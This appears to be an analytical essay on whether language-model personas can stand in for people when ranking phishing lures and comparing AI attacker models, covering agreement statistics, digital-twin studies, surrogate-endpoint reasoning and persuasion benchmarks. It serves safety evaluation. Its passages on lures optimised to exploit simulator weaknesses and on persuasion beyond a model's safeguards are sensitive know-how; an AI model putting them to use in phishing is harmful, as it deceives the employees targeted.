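Simulated targets are worth using to rank lures only if they outperform simpler methods. The obvious comparison is the NIST Phish Scale, a checklist-based method that people can apply themselves. It uses two factors to rate how difficult a phishing email is to detect. *Cues* are visible signs of fraud, such as spelling mistakes and suspicious web addresses. *Premise alignment* is how closely the email's topic matches what its recipients normally deal with.

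| Cues | Weak alignment | Medium alignment | Strong alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Medium | Hard | Hard |
| Some | Easy to medium | Medium | Hard |
| Many | Easy | Medium | Medium |

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training Does Not Work*, tested the scale at an American financial technology company with 12,511 employees. They randomly assigned staff to different kinds of training or none, then sent them simulated phishing emails of varying difficulty. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy lures and 15.0% of the hard ones. Training made no significant difference, so the choice of lure mattered more than training at this company.

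For ranking lures, the difference in click rates is more useful than the share of variance explained by the difficulty rating, which was only 0.7% (*η*² = 0.007). That share concerns individual clicks, and most people ignore both easy and hard lures, so even a large difference between lures explains little about what any one person will do. If half of the emails had a click rate of 7% and half had a rate of 15%, the difference would explain only about 1.6% of the variance, even though the second rate is more than double the first.

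Ranking lures with the scale requires someone who knows the workforce to judge how well each lure fits it, and two raters may disagree. The scale also has only a few broad levels, so many lures tie. A good simulator could improve on it by ordering the lures within a level, or by flagging an email that is rated as hard but would seem odd to the staff of a particular department.

The fair test applies the personas and the checklist to the same lures before anyone sees the human results. Suppose that a team tests twelve lures, four at each of three difficulty levels, and that every hard lure gets more clicks than every medium one, and every medium lure more than every easy one. Of the 66 pairs of lures, 48 contain lures from different levels. A simulator that recognised only the level, and ordered the lures within it at random, would have an average Kendall correlation of 48/66, or 0.73. On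 this set, a published correlation as high as 0.73 would therefore mean that the personas had added nothing to the checklist.

The team could also ask its security staff to rank the lures, since pooled human forecasts were about as accurate as GPT-4's in the social science experiments. Bickley reports that combining human and GPT-4 forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, so adding a simulator's ranking to the staff's might improve it even if the simulator is no more accurate than they are.

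The team should look closely at the 18 pairs of lures within the same difficulty level, whichever method it compares the personas with. People may click on these lures at similar rates, and as calculated earlier, separating rates of 8% and 10% takes about 3,200 people per lure. A smaller study could show whether personas distinguish easy lures from hard ones, but probably not whether they can rank lures of the same difficulty.

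## Does a persona predict what its human counterpart does?

Without a matched phishing test, the best evidence comes from surveys. In these, detailed personas predicted their human counterparts' answers weakly, and only a little better than personas with basic demographics did. People's earlier clicks also predict their next click poorly, so evaluators should expect low scores even from good personas.

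### Agreement beyond chance

*Raw agreement* is the share of pairs in which the person and the persona respond the same way. If 10 of 100 people click on a lure and 10 of their 100 personas do too, but both click in only one pair, raw agreement is 82%, because neither clicks in 81 pairs.

| | Persona clicks | Persona does not click | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person clicks | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Person does not click | 9 | 81 | 90 |
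| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The responses match in 1 + 81 = 82 pairs, so raw agreement is 82%. Unrelated clicks would match just as often, since 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.82. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this expected agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

*κ* = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.

These personas have exactly the right click rate but provide no information about who clicks.

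Raw agreement becomes more misleading as clicks get rarer, because more of it comes from pairs in which neither clicks. If 2% of people and 2% of personas click, the two groups will agree about 96% of the time even if their clicks are unrelated. In the example with 10 clicks each, if the personas had matched five of the ten people who clicked, raw agreement would be 90%, only eight points higher than before. Kappa would be 0.44.

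The *paired correlation* counts a click as 1 and no click as 0, then correlates the people's responses with the personas'. It equals kappa when both groups click at the same rate. If 50 of 100 personas click, including all ten whose counterparts did, kappa is 0.20 and the correlation is 0.33, because the extra clicks lower kappa more. The correlation can also use repeated responses, so a persona that clicks in 14 of 20 repeats can count as 0.7 instead of 1.

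Teams should calculate both measures separately for each lure. If they pool a lure that catches 2% of people with one that catches 20%, personas that click at random at the same rates will have a correlation of about 0.08 with their human counterparts, only because both groups click more on the stronger lure.

### How well people predict themselves

The university logs in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* show how consistently employees respond to phishing lures. Employees who clicked in one campaign clicked in their next one 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not clicked. Combined with the overall click rate of 12.5%, these figures imply that employees responded to successive lures in the same way about 82% of the time, with a kappa of 0.12. Predicting that nobody would click would have been right about 89% of the time, with a kappa of zero.

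Clicks were also only mildly concentrated among certain employees at the company that Lain and colleagues studied. About 32% of employees clicked on at least one of eight lures. If everyone who saw the same warnings had been equally likely to click, the figure would have been roughly 35%.

This inconsistency limits how well a persona can predict an employee's responses. A persona could match the employee's general readiness to click exactly and still respond to each email partly by chance, as the employee does. Its responses would then correlate with the employee's no better than the employee's own responses correlate with one another, which is about 0.12.

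A prediction based on several earlier responses can do better. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two of a person's responses, the average of *k* earlier responses correlates with the next one at

*ρ*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

With *ρ* = 0.12, the correlation is 0.12 for one earlier lure and 0.26 for nine. A longer record raises it further, but never above √0.12, about 0.35. The formula assumes that each person's readiness to click stays constant and that every pair of lures is equally related. A persona could exceed 0.35 only by also predicting which lures work on which people, for example that an accountant will open a fake invoice but ignore a fake parcel notice.

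A correlation of 0.12 between personas' and people's clicks would therefore be respectable, although it would look poor beside the correlations usual in other research. It would also be hard to detect, because a study would need about 540 pairs per lure for an 80% chance of finding it at the 5% significance level.

People's consistency also has several possible causes. Some employees may always be readier to click than others, clicking may become a habit, and in this programme every click opened a training page that could have changed what the person did next. To separate these causes, the researchers first allowed for differences between lures and found that employees who had just clicked were 11.6 percentage points more likely to click on the next lure. Controlling for stable differences between employees reduced the gap to 1.4 points. Their preferred model, which also adjusts for the fact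 that earlier behaviour determined who saw the training, estimated the gap at 7.1 points.

They treat 1.4 and 7.1 as the plausible limits for the combined effect of a click and its training page. They say stable differences between employees may explain 85% to 90% of the apparent persistence, but this share assumes the lower limit. At the upper limit, the adjustments remove only about 39% of the original gap. It is therefore uncertain whether employees' lasting traits matter more than their recent experience.

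A questionnaire can capture a lasting trait, but a persona can reproduce the effects of recent experience only if it has a record of its counterpart's clicks and training. The record should include the type of lure, because in the preferred model a previous click raised the chance of another by 4.1 points when the two lures shared no persuasion tactics and by 11.1 points when they used the same ones. The effect of a previous click almost disappeared when the training page discussed emotions or mental shortcuts and urged people to report such emails.

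Reporting was much more consistent than clicking. Of the employees who reported one lure, 42.6% reported the next, compared with 4.1% of those who had not reported the first. With an overall report rate of 5.6%, kappa is about 0.37. A matched test would be more likely to detect per-persona agreement if it recorded reports as well as clicks.

### Predicting individual phishing judgements

The closest research on phishing predicted whether particular people would judge an email to be phishing, not whether they would click. In the experiment it used, 297 participants each classified 60 emails as phishing or legitimate, ten before a training phase, 40 during it and ten afterwards. In 2024, researchers tested four methods of predicting those answers.

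One model used *instance-based learning*, which is based on a theory that people make decisions by recalling similar past cases. For each new email, it looks up the most similar emails the participant has already seen and what happened with them. Another model used the same idea but learned from the data which remembered emails to weigh most. The other two were language models, GPT-3.5 and a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on participants' answers. The researchers trained on each person's first ten answers and tested on the remaining 50, then trained on the first 50 and tested on the last ten.

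The two models that learned from the data, including the fine-tuned Llama, did worse when they had only ten answers per person. GPT-3.5 did only slightly worse, probably because it relied on what it had already learned about phishing. When trained on only ten answers per person, every model except the instance-based one became less accurate on the last ten emails, which were deliberately unlike the earlier ones.

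With enough data, the models other than GPT-3.5 were generally better at predicting the answers of people who were good at spotting phishing than those of people who were bad at it. The researchers suggest that someone who makes many mistakes may be mixing several poor strategies, which are hard to learn from a few answers. This would be a serious weakness in a simulated target, because attackers are most likely to deceive people who misjudge emails.

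High agreement is easier on this task than it seems. A model that always gives the correct answer will agree with a person as often as that person is correct. Only two of the last ten emails were phishing, so a model that called every email legitimate would agree with a perfectly accurate participant 80% of the time. An earlier instance-based model, in *Modeling Phishing Decision using Instance Based Learning and Natural Language Processing*, predicted people's responses to emails with more than 80% accuracy. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how often the participants were right and how often they called an email phishing.

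Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are long obsolete, but the method is still useful because it compares a language model with a simple model of memory that needs no persona. *Privileged Learning for Instance Representation in Cognitive Models of Phishing Decisions* continues this research by combining instance-based learning with a neural network that measures how similar two emails are. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University compare the classifications of instance-based models with those of people to design better training.

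### Survey respondents and false claims

Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, built personas from real survey participants and tested them on false claims, a form of deception related to phishing. The surveys asked 486 Americans about health, 377 Americans about climate change and 708 South Koreans about pandemic politics. Participants said whether they believed several false claims and whether they would share them. Each persona received its counterpart's demographics, attitudes and media habits, and a description of the people they talked to. The models included GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4.1 Fast and Olmo 3.1 32B.

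The first column of figures below is the rank correlation between people's answers and the average answers of all the models playing them. The next two columns show the share of variation in answers that a regression on the profiles could explain, first for people and then for personas.

| Answer | Correlation between people and personas | Explained in people | Explained in personas |
|---|---|---|---|
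| Health, belief | 0.24 | 6.9% | 83.1% |
| Health, sharing | 0.28 | 19.1% | 86.2% |
| Climate, belief | 0.29 | 10.2% | 75.9% |
| Climate, sharing | 0.15 | 20.5% | 75.2% |
| Politics, belief | 0.32 | 22.8% | 74.0% |
| Politics, sharing | 0.02 | 4.2% | 58.0% |

The correlations are low, but the profiles contained only limited information about people's answers. The square root of the explained share is roughly the correlation between the regression's predictions and people's answers. For belief in the health claims this is √0.069, or about 0.26, so the personas' 0.24 was nearly as good. For sharing the climate claims, the regression reached about 0.45 and the personas only 0.15. The regression had an advantage because it was fitted to other participants' answers, which the personas did not have. But a team that already has some human responses could easily fit such a regression, so it is another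 simple baseline to compare personas against.

The personas were also far too predictable. Their profiles explained most of the variation in their answers, whereas people with similar profiles often answered differently. Attitudes such as trust in science strongly affected the models' answers, while descriptions of people's social contacts had almost no effect, although those contacts helped predict the real answers. A phishing persona's behavior might similarly depend too much on a line about being careful online, and too little on whether its human counterpart often gets requests from the colleague the lure imitates.

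Belief and sharing were also too closely linked among the personas. The rank correlation between them was 0.93 for health, 0.96 for climate and 0.75 for politics, compared with 0.61, 0.42 and 0.34 among people. People sometimes share claims they doubt and keep quiet about claims they believe. If the same error occurs with phishing, personas will click on almost every email they consider genuine, whereas many people who trust an email still ignore it because they are busy or uninterested.

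The choice of model strongly affected some answers. For belief in the political claims, the correlation was 0.43 with GPT-5.1 but about zero with the reasoning version of Olmo. No model or prompt format was consistently best, so an evaluator couldn't safely choose one based on a single survey.

### Digital twins with hundreds of answers

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each persona its counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and other topics. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and 1,784 took part. The main results come from GPT-4.1.

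Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as 1 minus the average difference between the person's answer and the persona's, as a fraction of the scale's range. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation across people between the human and persona answers, then averaged these correlations.

| What the persona contained | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
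| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The extra answers made no significant difference to accuracy compared with demographics alone, but they improved the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Personas with only demographics might both answer 3, while detailed personas might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but only the detailed personas put the two people in the right order. For phishing, such personas could help identify the more vulnerable employees without giving the right click probability for anyone.

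Identical personas still had a correlation of 0.08 because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question, and the model responded to the differences. The full correlation of 0.197 therefore overestimates how much the personas captured about individuals. Pooling lures of different strengths causes the same problem.

Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the earlier survey data, but GPT-4.1 at a temperature of zero did best overall, with a correlation of only 0.232. These models are about a year old or more, so current ones might do better.

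Two earlier studies of digital twins seem much more encouraging. One built personas from two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people and reported a relative accuracy of 85%. The other used the same survey data as Peng and colleagues and reported 88%. *Relative accuracy* is how accurately a persona predicts a person's answers, divided by how accurately the person reproduces them when asked again. In the second study, the personas' accuracy was 72%, which implies that people reproduced their own answers with about 82% accuracy.

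Dividing a persona's accuracy by people's own consistency is sensible, but the ratio doesn't correct for chance. In the university phishing logs, people repeated their previous response about 82% of the time, while a persona that never clicked would have matched 89% of their next responses. That persona's relative accuracy would be 109%, even though it would identify none of the people who clicked. For clicks, the ratio should use kappa or the correlation instead of accuracy.

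The interview study also reported a much higher correlation than Peng and colleagues found, but the two figures aren't comparable. The interview study correlated each person's answers with their persona's across many questions, so a persona can score well by giving generally popular answers. Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation across people for each question, which is what a security team needs if it wants to know which employees will click on a lure.

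### Group averages and missing variation

A model can predict a group's average response accurately but fail to predict the responses of individual members. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier study in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with the average human ratings. Averaging removes the disagreements between people, so this result can't show whether the model would predict any particular person's rating.

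Schröder and colleagues then made small wording changes to 30 of the scenarios that greatly changed their meaning. In one, a man cuts off an elder's beard to shame him, and in the new version he does it to shave him. People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, where negative numbers mean immoral, but GPT-4's only moved from −3.90 to −3.82. GPT-4's ratings of the new version also varied much less than people's, with a standard deviation of 0.17 compared with 2.26. Lures can also differ by a word or two that matters to the recipient, such as the name of a real supplier, so accurate predictions on familiar lures may not carry over to altered ones.

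Even detailed personas vary less than people do. In the digital-twin study, the standard deviation of their answers was smaller than that of people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. The detailed personas' answers differed from people's by an average of 25.2% of the scale, from those of personas without any personal information by 17.5%, and from those of personas with demographics alone by 13.2%. Peng and colleagues interpret this as stereotyping, in which the model gives the answer it associates with someone's age, education or politics instead of using the rest of their record. The distances alone don't prove this, because human answers contain random variation that even a very good persona could not match. But the negligible gain in accuracy from hundreds of extra answers also supports their interpretation.

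Stereotypes can produce convincing group differences that are wrong. If a model reproduces the stereotype that older people are easily deceived, its older personas will click more often whether or not older employees do, and a team might train the wrong staff. The errors may also be larger for some groups than others. Peng and colleagues' personas were more accurate for people with higher incomes and more education, and in *Lost in Simulation* the calibration error was larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English.

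With phishing, this kind of missing variation appears only when the same personas receive many lures. Suppose everyone gets ten lures, each with an average click rate of 10%. If all the personas are equally likely to click, about 35% will never click and 7% will click at least three times. Now suppose people's readiness to click varies enough to produce the correlation of 0.12 between a person's responses to different lures, and follows a beta distribution, a common model for probabilities that differ between people. Then about 50% of people will never click and 13% will click at least three times. The personas would match the human click rate on every lure but include only about half as many repeat clickers.

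## Is the right order of lures enough to compare attacker models?

Getting the lures in the right order is not generally enough to compare attacker models. An attacker's score is normally an average over its lures, and averages depend on the size of the gaps between click rates as well as on their order. Under some conditions the ranking of attackers is still reliable, and an evaluator can partly check whether those conditions hold without sending anything to people.

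### The case for relying on order

Someone who asks which of two attacker models is more dangerous has asked about order, so demanding correct click rates seems excessive. Researchers who simulate the users of search and recommendation systems have made this argument formally. Zhang and Balog (2020), in *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via User Simulation*, wanted simulated users to respond realistically, but their condition for predicting a system's performance concerns order alone. If *M*(*S*, *U*) is the performance of system *S* with real users *U*, and *U*\* are the simulated users, then for any two systems

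if *M*(*S*₁, *U*) < *M*(*S*₂, *U*), then *M*(*S*₁, *U*\*) < *M*(*S*₂, *U*\*).

For phishing, the systems are attacker models and performance is the average click rate.

The order of lures may also hold across settings better than click rates do. Personalised lures worked better than generic ones both with the volunteers in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet study and with staff at TU Braunschweig, although the volunteers clicked far more often. Without information about the setting, a simulator could get the order right in both cases but could not match both click rates. Also, if every attacker faces the same simulated target, an error that adds the same number of percentage points to every lure's click rate does not change the difference between attackers.

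Experiments on search engines support this argument. *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested four simple simulators of search users. On one collection of real search sessions, the simulator that a classifier most easily distinguished from real users ranked ten search systems most accurately, with a Kendall correlation of 0.96. Across 48 configurations, a simulator's performance on this test of human-likeness was almost unrelated to how accurately it ranked systems (*r* = 0.09). *AutoSim* (2026) reports that a simulated searcher ranks systems in the same order as human assessors at NIST when the systems differ clearly in quality.

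But ranking search systems is easier than ranking attackers. Zerhoudi generated the ten systems artificially, with a wide range of quality, and the correct order came from judgements of which documents were relevant, not from what searchers did. *AutoSim* attributes its agreement with the assessors to the model's ability to judge relevance, while the persona is said to contribute behavioural realism. A strong model can judge from the text whether a document answers a question, but whether a busy person will click on an email also depends on the person and the day.

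### The right order of lures and the wrong order of attackers

Suppose that attackers A and B each write two lures, and that the evaluator sends all four to people and to personas.

| Lure | People who click | Personas that click |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 9% | 18% |
| A2 | 11% | 22% |
| B1 | 2% | 10% |
| B2 | 16% | 70% |
| Average for A | 10% | 20% |
| Average for B | 9% | 40% |

Personas and people rank the four lures identically. But A is slightly more successful with people, while B appears twice as successful with personas.

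This happens because the simulated rate rises unevenly with the human rate. It rises by only 12 points as the human rate goes from 2% to 11%, then by 48 points as the human rate goes from 11% to 16%. B's strong lure therefore gains far more than A's two moderate ones, which raises B's average. The same would happen with hundreds of lures if A's were consistently moderate and B's were a mix of very weak and fairly strong.

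A and B are nearly equal, and it would take about 13,500 people per attacker to reliably detect the difference between 10% and 9%. Confusing them still matters because B appears twice as dangerous in the simulation, and nobody reading that result would suspect that the order was in doubt.

The jump from 22% to 70% is steep, but a smoother map can also reverse the order. If the simulated rates for B1, A1, A2 and B2 were 0.2, 19, 32 and 63%, B would still lead A, with an average of 31.6% against 25.5%. Personas tend to give near-unanimous answers, which could produce a map like this.

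A map that flattens out at the top causes the opposite error. Suppose B2 succeeded with 20% of people, so that B led A by 11% to 10%, but the simulated rates for B1, A1, A2 and B2 were 10%, 40%, 45% and 50%. A would then lead by 42.5% to 30% in the simulation. An evaluator who doesn't know the shape of the map therefore can't tell whether it favours attackers with consistent lures or those with a few very strong ones.

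Economists have the same problem with happiness surveys, where the answers have an order but the numbers assigned to them are arbitrary. A three-point scale could run 1, 2, 3 or 1, 2, 10, and the choice may change which of two groups has the higher average. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) summarises work on such reversals by Bond and Lang and by Schröder and Yitzhaki. A simulated click rate is the same kind of scale if all we know is that it rises with the human rate.

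### When the attackers' order is safe

The order is safe if a single increasing straight line converts human rates into simulated ones for both attackers. Write the line as

*s* = *a* + *b* × *h*, with *b* greater than zero,

where *h* is a lure's human rate and *s* its simulated rate. Averaging over each attacker's lures and subtracting gives

average *s* for A − average *s* for B = *b* × (average *h* for A − average *h* for B).

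The constant *a* cancels out and *b* is positive, so the attacker with the higher average rate against people also has the higher average rate against personas. With *a* = 8 points and *b* = 3, for example, the four lures in the table would have simulated rates of 35, 41, 14 and 56%, and A would lead by 38% to 35% on average.

Real maps will not be perfectly straight, but small departures are tolerable. If every simulated rate lies within *e* points of the line, so does each attacker's average, and the simulation must rank two attackers correctly whenever their human averages differ by more than 2*e*/*b*. With *b* = 3 and errors of up to 6 points, the ranking must be right if the human averages differ by more than 4 points, but it may be wrong if the gap is smaller.

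The averages also keep their order, whatever the shape of the map, if A's lures are at least as good as B's throughout the range. With equal numbers of lures, this means that A's weakest lure does at least as well as B's weakest, A's second weakest at least as well as B's, and so on. With unequal numbers, it means that the share of A's lures above any given click rate is at least as large as the share of B's. Every increasing map preserves these comparisons, so it also preserves the order of the averages. This condition is called *first-order stochastic dominance*, and *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) states that every increasing transformation preserves an order of averages if and only if the condition holds. It fails in the table because A's weaker lure does better than B's (9% against 2%) but A's stronger lure does worse (11% against 16%).

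Dominance depends only on order, so if personas rank all the lures correctly, an evaluator can check for it using simulated rates alone. In the table, the simulated rates are 18% and 22% for A and 10% and 70% for B. Neither attacker dominates, so the evaluator would know that B's 20-point lead might not be real. The check requires the right order across both attackers' lures combined, not just within each attacker's lures.

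Closely matched attackers will often fail this check. The evaluator can then borrow a practice from the happiness literature. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) advises analysts to report routinely whether their results survive increasing transformations of the scale. In the four-lure example, B has the higher average simulated rate, but A leads on the share of lures that catch more than 15% of personas, with two out of two against B's one out of two. The evaluator should not use a result that changes so easily to decide which model is more dangerous.

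Another option is a score that depends only on order, such as how often a randomly chosen lure from A has a higher click rate than a randomly chosen lure from B. A simulator that ranks lures correctly will always get this score right. In the table it is 50%, since each attacker wins two of the four possible pairings. But the score doesn't measure how many people each attacker catches. Suppose one attacker's three lures have click rates of 1, 1 and 40%, and another's all have rates of 3%. The second attacker wins six of the nine pairings, but the first catches almost five times as many people, and an attacker who can discover which lures work will care about the one with the 40% rate.

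### When the simulator treats attackers differently

So far we have used the same rate map for both attackers. But a simulated target might respond more readily to one attacker's style, for instance because the same company trained the target and that attacker. Suppose that personas click on attacker C's lures at twice the human rate and on attacker D's at four times the human rate.

| Lure | People who click | Personas that click |
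|---|---|---|
| C1 | 10% | 20% |
| C2 | 12% | 24% |
| D1 | 6% | 24% |
| D2 | 8% | 32% |
| Average for C | 11% | 22% |
| Average for D | 7% | 28% |

Each attacker's rates now lie exactly on a straight line, and D's lures dominate C's among the personas, but the simulation still ranks the two attackers in the wrong order. A matched comparison that used only C's lures would show a perfect correlation and would not reveal this error.

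Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. Waiting to see whether a drug prevents deaths can take years, so trials often measure a *surrogate endpoint*, an earlier outcome such as cholesterol or blood sugar. A simulated click is a surrogate for a human click, and attacker models correspond to the treatments.

*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows that a surrogate can be perfectly correlated with the true outcome within each treatment group and still put the groups in the wrong order. This happens if the line relating the two outcomes is steeper in one group than in the other, as it is for C and D. One of its examples is hormone replacement therapy with oestrogen and progestin. The therapy lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol generally have less heart disease, but a randomised trial found that it increased cardiac events. *Reporting of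 surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes drugs that suppressed abnormal heart rhythms but later turned out to increase deaths.

The 2003 paper also explains how different lines can arise when a surrogate lumps together unlike events. In one trial, fewer men developed prostate cancer on the drug finasteride than on placebo, but a larger fraction of the men on finasteride had high-grade cancer, which is more often fatal. Simulated clicks could also combine unlike events. Some may come from a pretext that would also deceive people, and others from fluent, courteous wording that a model responds to but a busy reader ignores. An attacker that gets most of its simulated clicks from such wording will look more effective against people than it is.

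Under the *Prentice criterion*, the inference is valid if the true outcome has the same distribution at each value of the surrogate, whichever treatment someone received. For phishing, lures with the same simulated rate should catch the same share of people, regardless of which model wrote them. C2 and D1 both have a simulated rate of 24%, but one catches 12% of people and the other 6%, so the criterion fails. Testing it requires a matched comparison that includes lures from both attackers.

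A weaker set of conditions is enough for the order alone. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three, taken from earlier work by Parast and colleagues. Applied to phishing, they guarantee that attacker C is at least as successful as D with people if:

- lures that do better with personas also tend to do better with people;
- C's lures dominate D's among personas;
- at any given simulated rate, C's lures do at least as well with people as D's.

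Attackers A and B fail the dominance condition in either direction. Concluding that D is better than C would violate the last condition. That condition allows a bias towards the attacker that comes second, so if a simulated target favours D but still ranks C first, and C's lures dominate, the evaluator can trust that order.

Even a successful test applies only to the attackers it included. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) says that conditions verified in one study protect the next only if the relationship between surrogate and outcome stays exactly the same, which the paper describes as unlikely. Evaluators want simulated targets mainly for new attacker models, whose lures may differ from any that people have received. The 2003 paper warns of a similar problem with new classes of drug. Statins lower cholesterol and reduce cardiovascular events, but that success did not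 carry over to hormone therapy.

### Weak persuasion that works on language models

The clearest sign that a simulated target can favour the wrong attacker comes from research on persuasion. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people and three simulated targets report how much they agreed with a claim after each message from a model trying to persuade them. The first simulated target was an ordinary language model playing a person. The second also had a written description of how the person's beliefs fitted together. The third kept those beliefs in a *Bayesian network*, a set of linked probabilities that a formula updated after each message, and used a language model to write the replies.

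The researchers then tested a deliberately poor persuader that only repeated one sentence saying the claim was true or false. On a scale from 0 to 1, it moved the ordinary simulated target's opinion 0.076 more than GPT-5 did and that of the target with the written description 0.098 more, but it moved the Bayesian target's opinion 0.069 less. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5 barely changed the ordinary target's opinion, while the repeated sentence moved it from 0.03 to 0.92.

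These differences changed the ranking of the six persuaders, which were the repeated sentence, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Claude Opus 4.7. The repeated sentence ranked second with the ordinary target, first with the target that had the written description, and last with the Bayesian target. Gemini was also much less persuasive with the Bayesian target than with the other two.

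Moore and colleagues did not try the repeated sentence on people, so its last place is only a reasonable assumption. There is less evidence that the Bayesian target is a good model of people in general. GPT-5.4 rated its conversations about as human-like as real ones (81 against 80 out of 100, compared with about 64 for the other targets), but these are a language model's ratings. When the researchers started each simulator from a real person's beliefs and compared the outcome with what another person with similar beliefs did, the three simulators were almost equally accurate, with errors of 0.143 to 0.145.

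Agreeing with a repeated sentence is not the same as clicking on a link, but the test is easy to adapt. An evaluator can include a control attacker that sends only crude, generic messages of a type known to fail with people. If the control ranks above capable models when tested on the personas, the personas' ranking of attackers isn't usable. A matched comparison of only well-written lures would not reveal this fault.

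### Attackers optimised against the simulator

Attacker models can also learn what a particular simulated target responds to. A developer might train a model against that target, or the model might write many lures and keep the one that personas fall for most often. Either process selects lures that deceive people well, but also lures whose success the simulator overestimates.

Suppose a candidate lure's success with personas correlates at 0.7 with its success with people, both follow a normal distribution, and we measure both in standard deviations from the average candidate. Attacker E writes 100 candidates and sends the one that does best with personas. On average, this lure scores about 2.5 with personas but 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 with people. Attacker F doesn't select, but its typical lure scores 2 with people and therefore about 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 with personas. The simulation ranks E well ahead,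 by 2.5 to 1.4, although F is more successful with people, by 2 to 1.75.

The selection did make E more dangerous, because 1.75 is much better than average. But the simulator's estimate of the gain is wrong by enough to change the order. The error grows with the number of candidates. Training may also increase it, because training can find weaknesses in the simulator that no ordinary lure would exploit, such as a readiness to accept a repeated sentence. For this reason, Moore and colleagues warn against using simulated targets as training objectives.

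An evaluator can reduce the problem by scoring attackers with a simulated target they couldn't access, preferably one from a different model family. This helps less if both targets share the same weakness, as the two ordinary language-model targets did. The winning lures should then be tested on people, because their simulated rates are the most likely to be too high. A high rank correlation measured on lures written before the optimisation is weak evidence that the simulated target ranks the winning lures correctly.

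### Nine ways to rank fifteen models

Even if simulated targets ranked attackers correctly on one task, the order might not hold for another. In October 2026, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie tested this in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* by running nine published methods of measuring persuasion on the same fifteen models. The tasks ranged from rewriting a text to make it more persuasive to playing a con artist who asks for a donation, but none was a phishing test. In methods that needed them, GPT-4.1 mini played the simulated person and GPT-4o was the judge.

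Eight of the nine methods gave stable scores, meaning that two halves of the same test ranked the models similarly. But these eight agreed only weakly with one another. Their mean Spearman correlation was 0.25, or 0.29 after correcting for random noise. Across all nine methods, seven different models came first at least once.

| Models compared | Mean rank correlation between methods |
|---|---|
| All fifteen | 0.25 |
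| Ten models run locally, mostly smaller | 0.35 |
| Five models reached through an API | 0.00 |

The five API models were Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5. They were the most advanced in the study, so the methods agreed least about the models that matter most for safety. Five models are few to rank, and these may be close in quality. Even so, an average of zero means that the order of these five on one task did not, on average, help predict their order on another.

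Changing the simulated person made less difference. The researchers reran two of the methods on twenty items with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target instead of GPT-4.1 mini, and the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. The 0.77 came from the method that measures changes of opinion. Repeating a fifth of the items in that method with the original target gave a correlation of 0.85, so much of the change in rankings may be noise. The 0.83 is weaker evidence about simulated people because the other method uses a judge model to score the attempt and doesn't count the target's decision.

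Dementaviciute and colleagues had no human ranking to use as a standard. Two language models may agree because both resemble people or because both make the same mistakes, and these correlations can't distinguish between those explanations. The researchers also couldn't rule out bias towards a model family. OpenAI made the main simulated person, the judge and two of the fifteen models, and Anthropic made the replacement and Claude Fable 5.1. A partial check would be to test attackers from both companies against targets from both. If each attacker did better against its own company's target, at least one of the targets would be biased. Even if neither did, the targets could still share a bias relative to people.

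### Refusing and failing

Part of the disagreement between the nine methods comes from refusals, which Dementaviciute and colleagues scored as zero. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every round of a game in which it had to trick someone into saying a codeword. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B also refused nearly every attempt at the con-artist task. Excluding refused and empty attempts raised the mean correlation from 0.25 to 0.34.

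A score that counts refusals as failures combines two quantities:

overall success = share of tasks attempted × success when attempted.

One of the nine methods asks a model to write a paragraph supporting a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the claim instead. When it did support the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. If the corrections never persuaded anyone, its overall success rate would be about 0.36 × 0.91 = 33%. A model that complied 88% of the time and had the median success rate would rank higher, at 0.88 × 0.63 = 55%, because it complied more often, even though it was less persuasive when it did.

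Calibrating the simulated target can't correct this problem, because real people would produce the same misleading order if they received the same paragraphs. An evaluator should report both parts of the score. The overall figure describes what someone gets from the released model by asking plainly, while success when attempted is closer to what they could get by evading its safeguards.

Measuring success only on attempted tasks also introduces bias, because models refuse different tasks. If one attacker model refuses the most blatant phishing tasks and another attempts everything, their lures come from different sets of tasks. The comparison is fairer if it uses only the tasks that both attempted, or if the developer tests a version of each model from before its final safety training.

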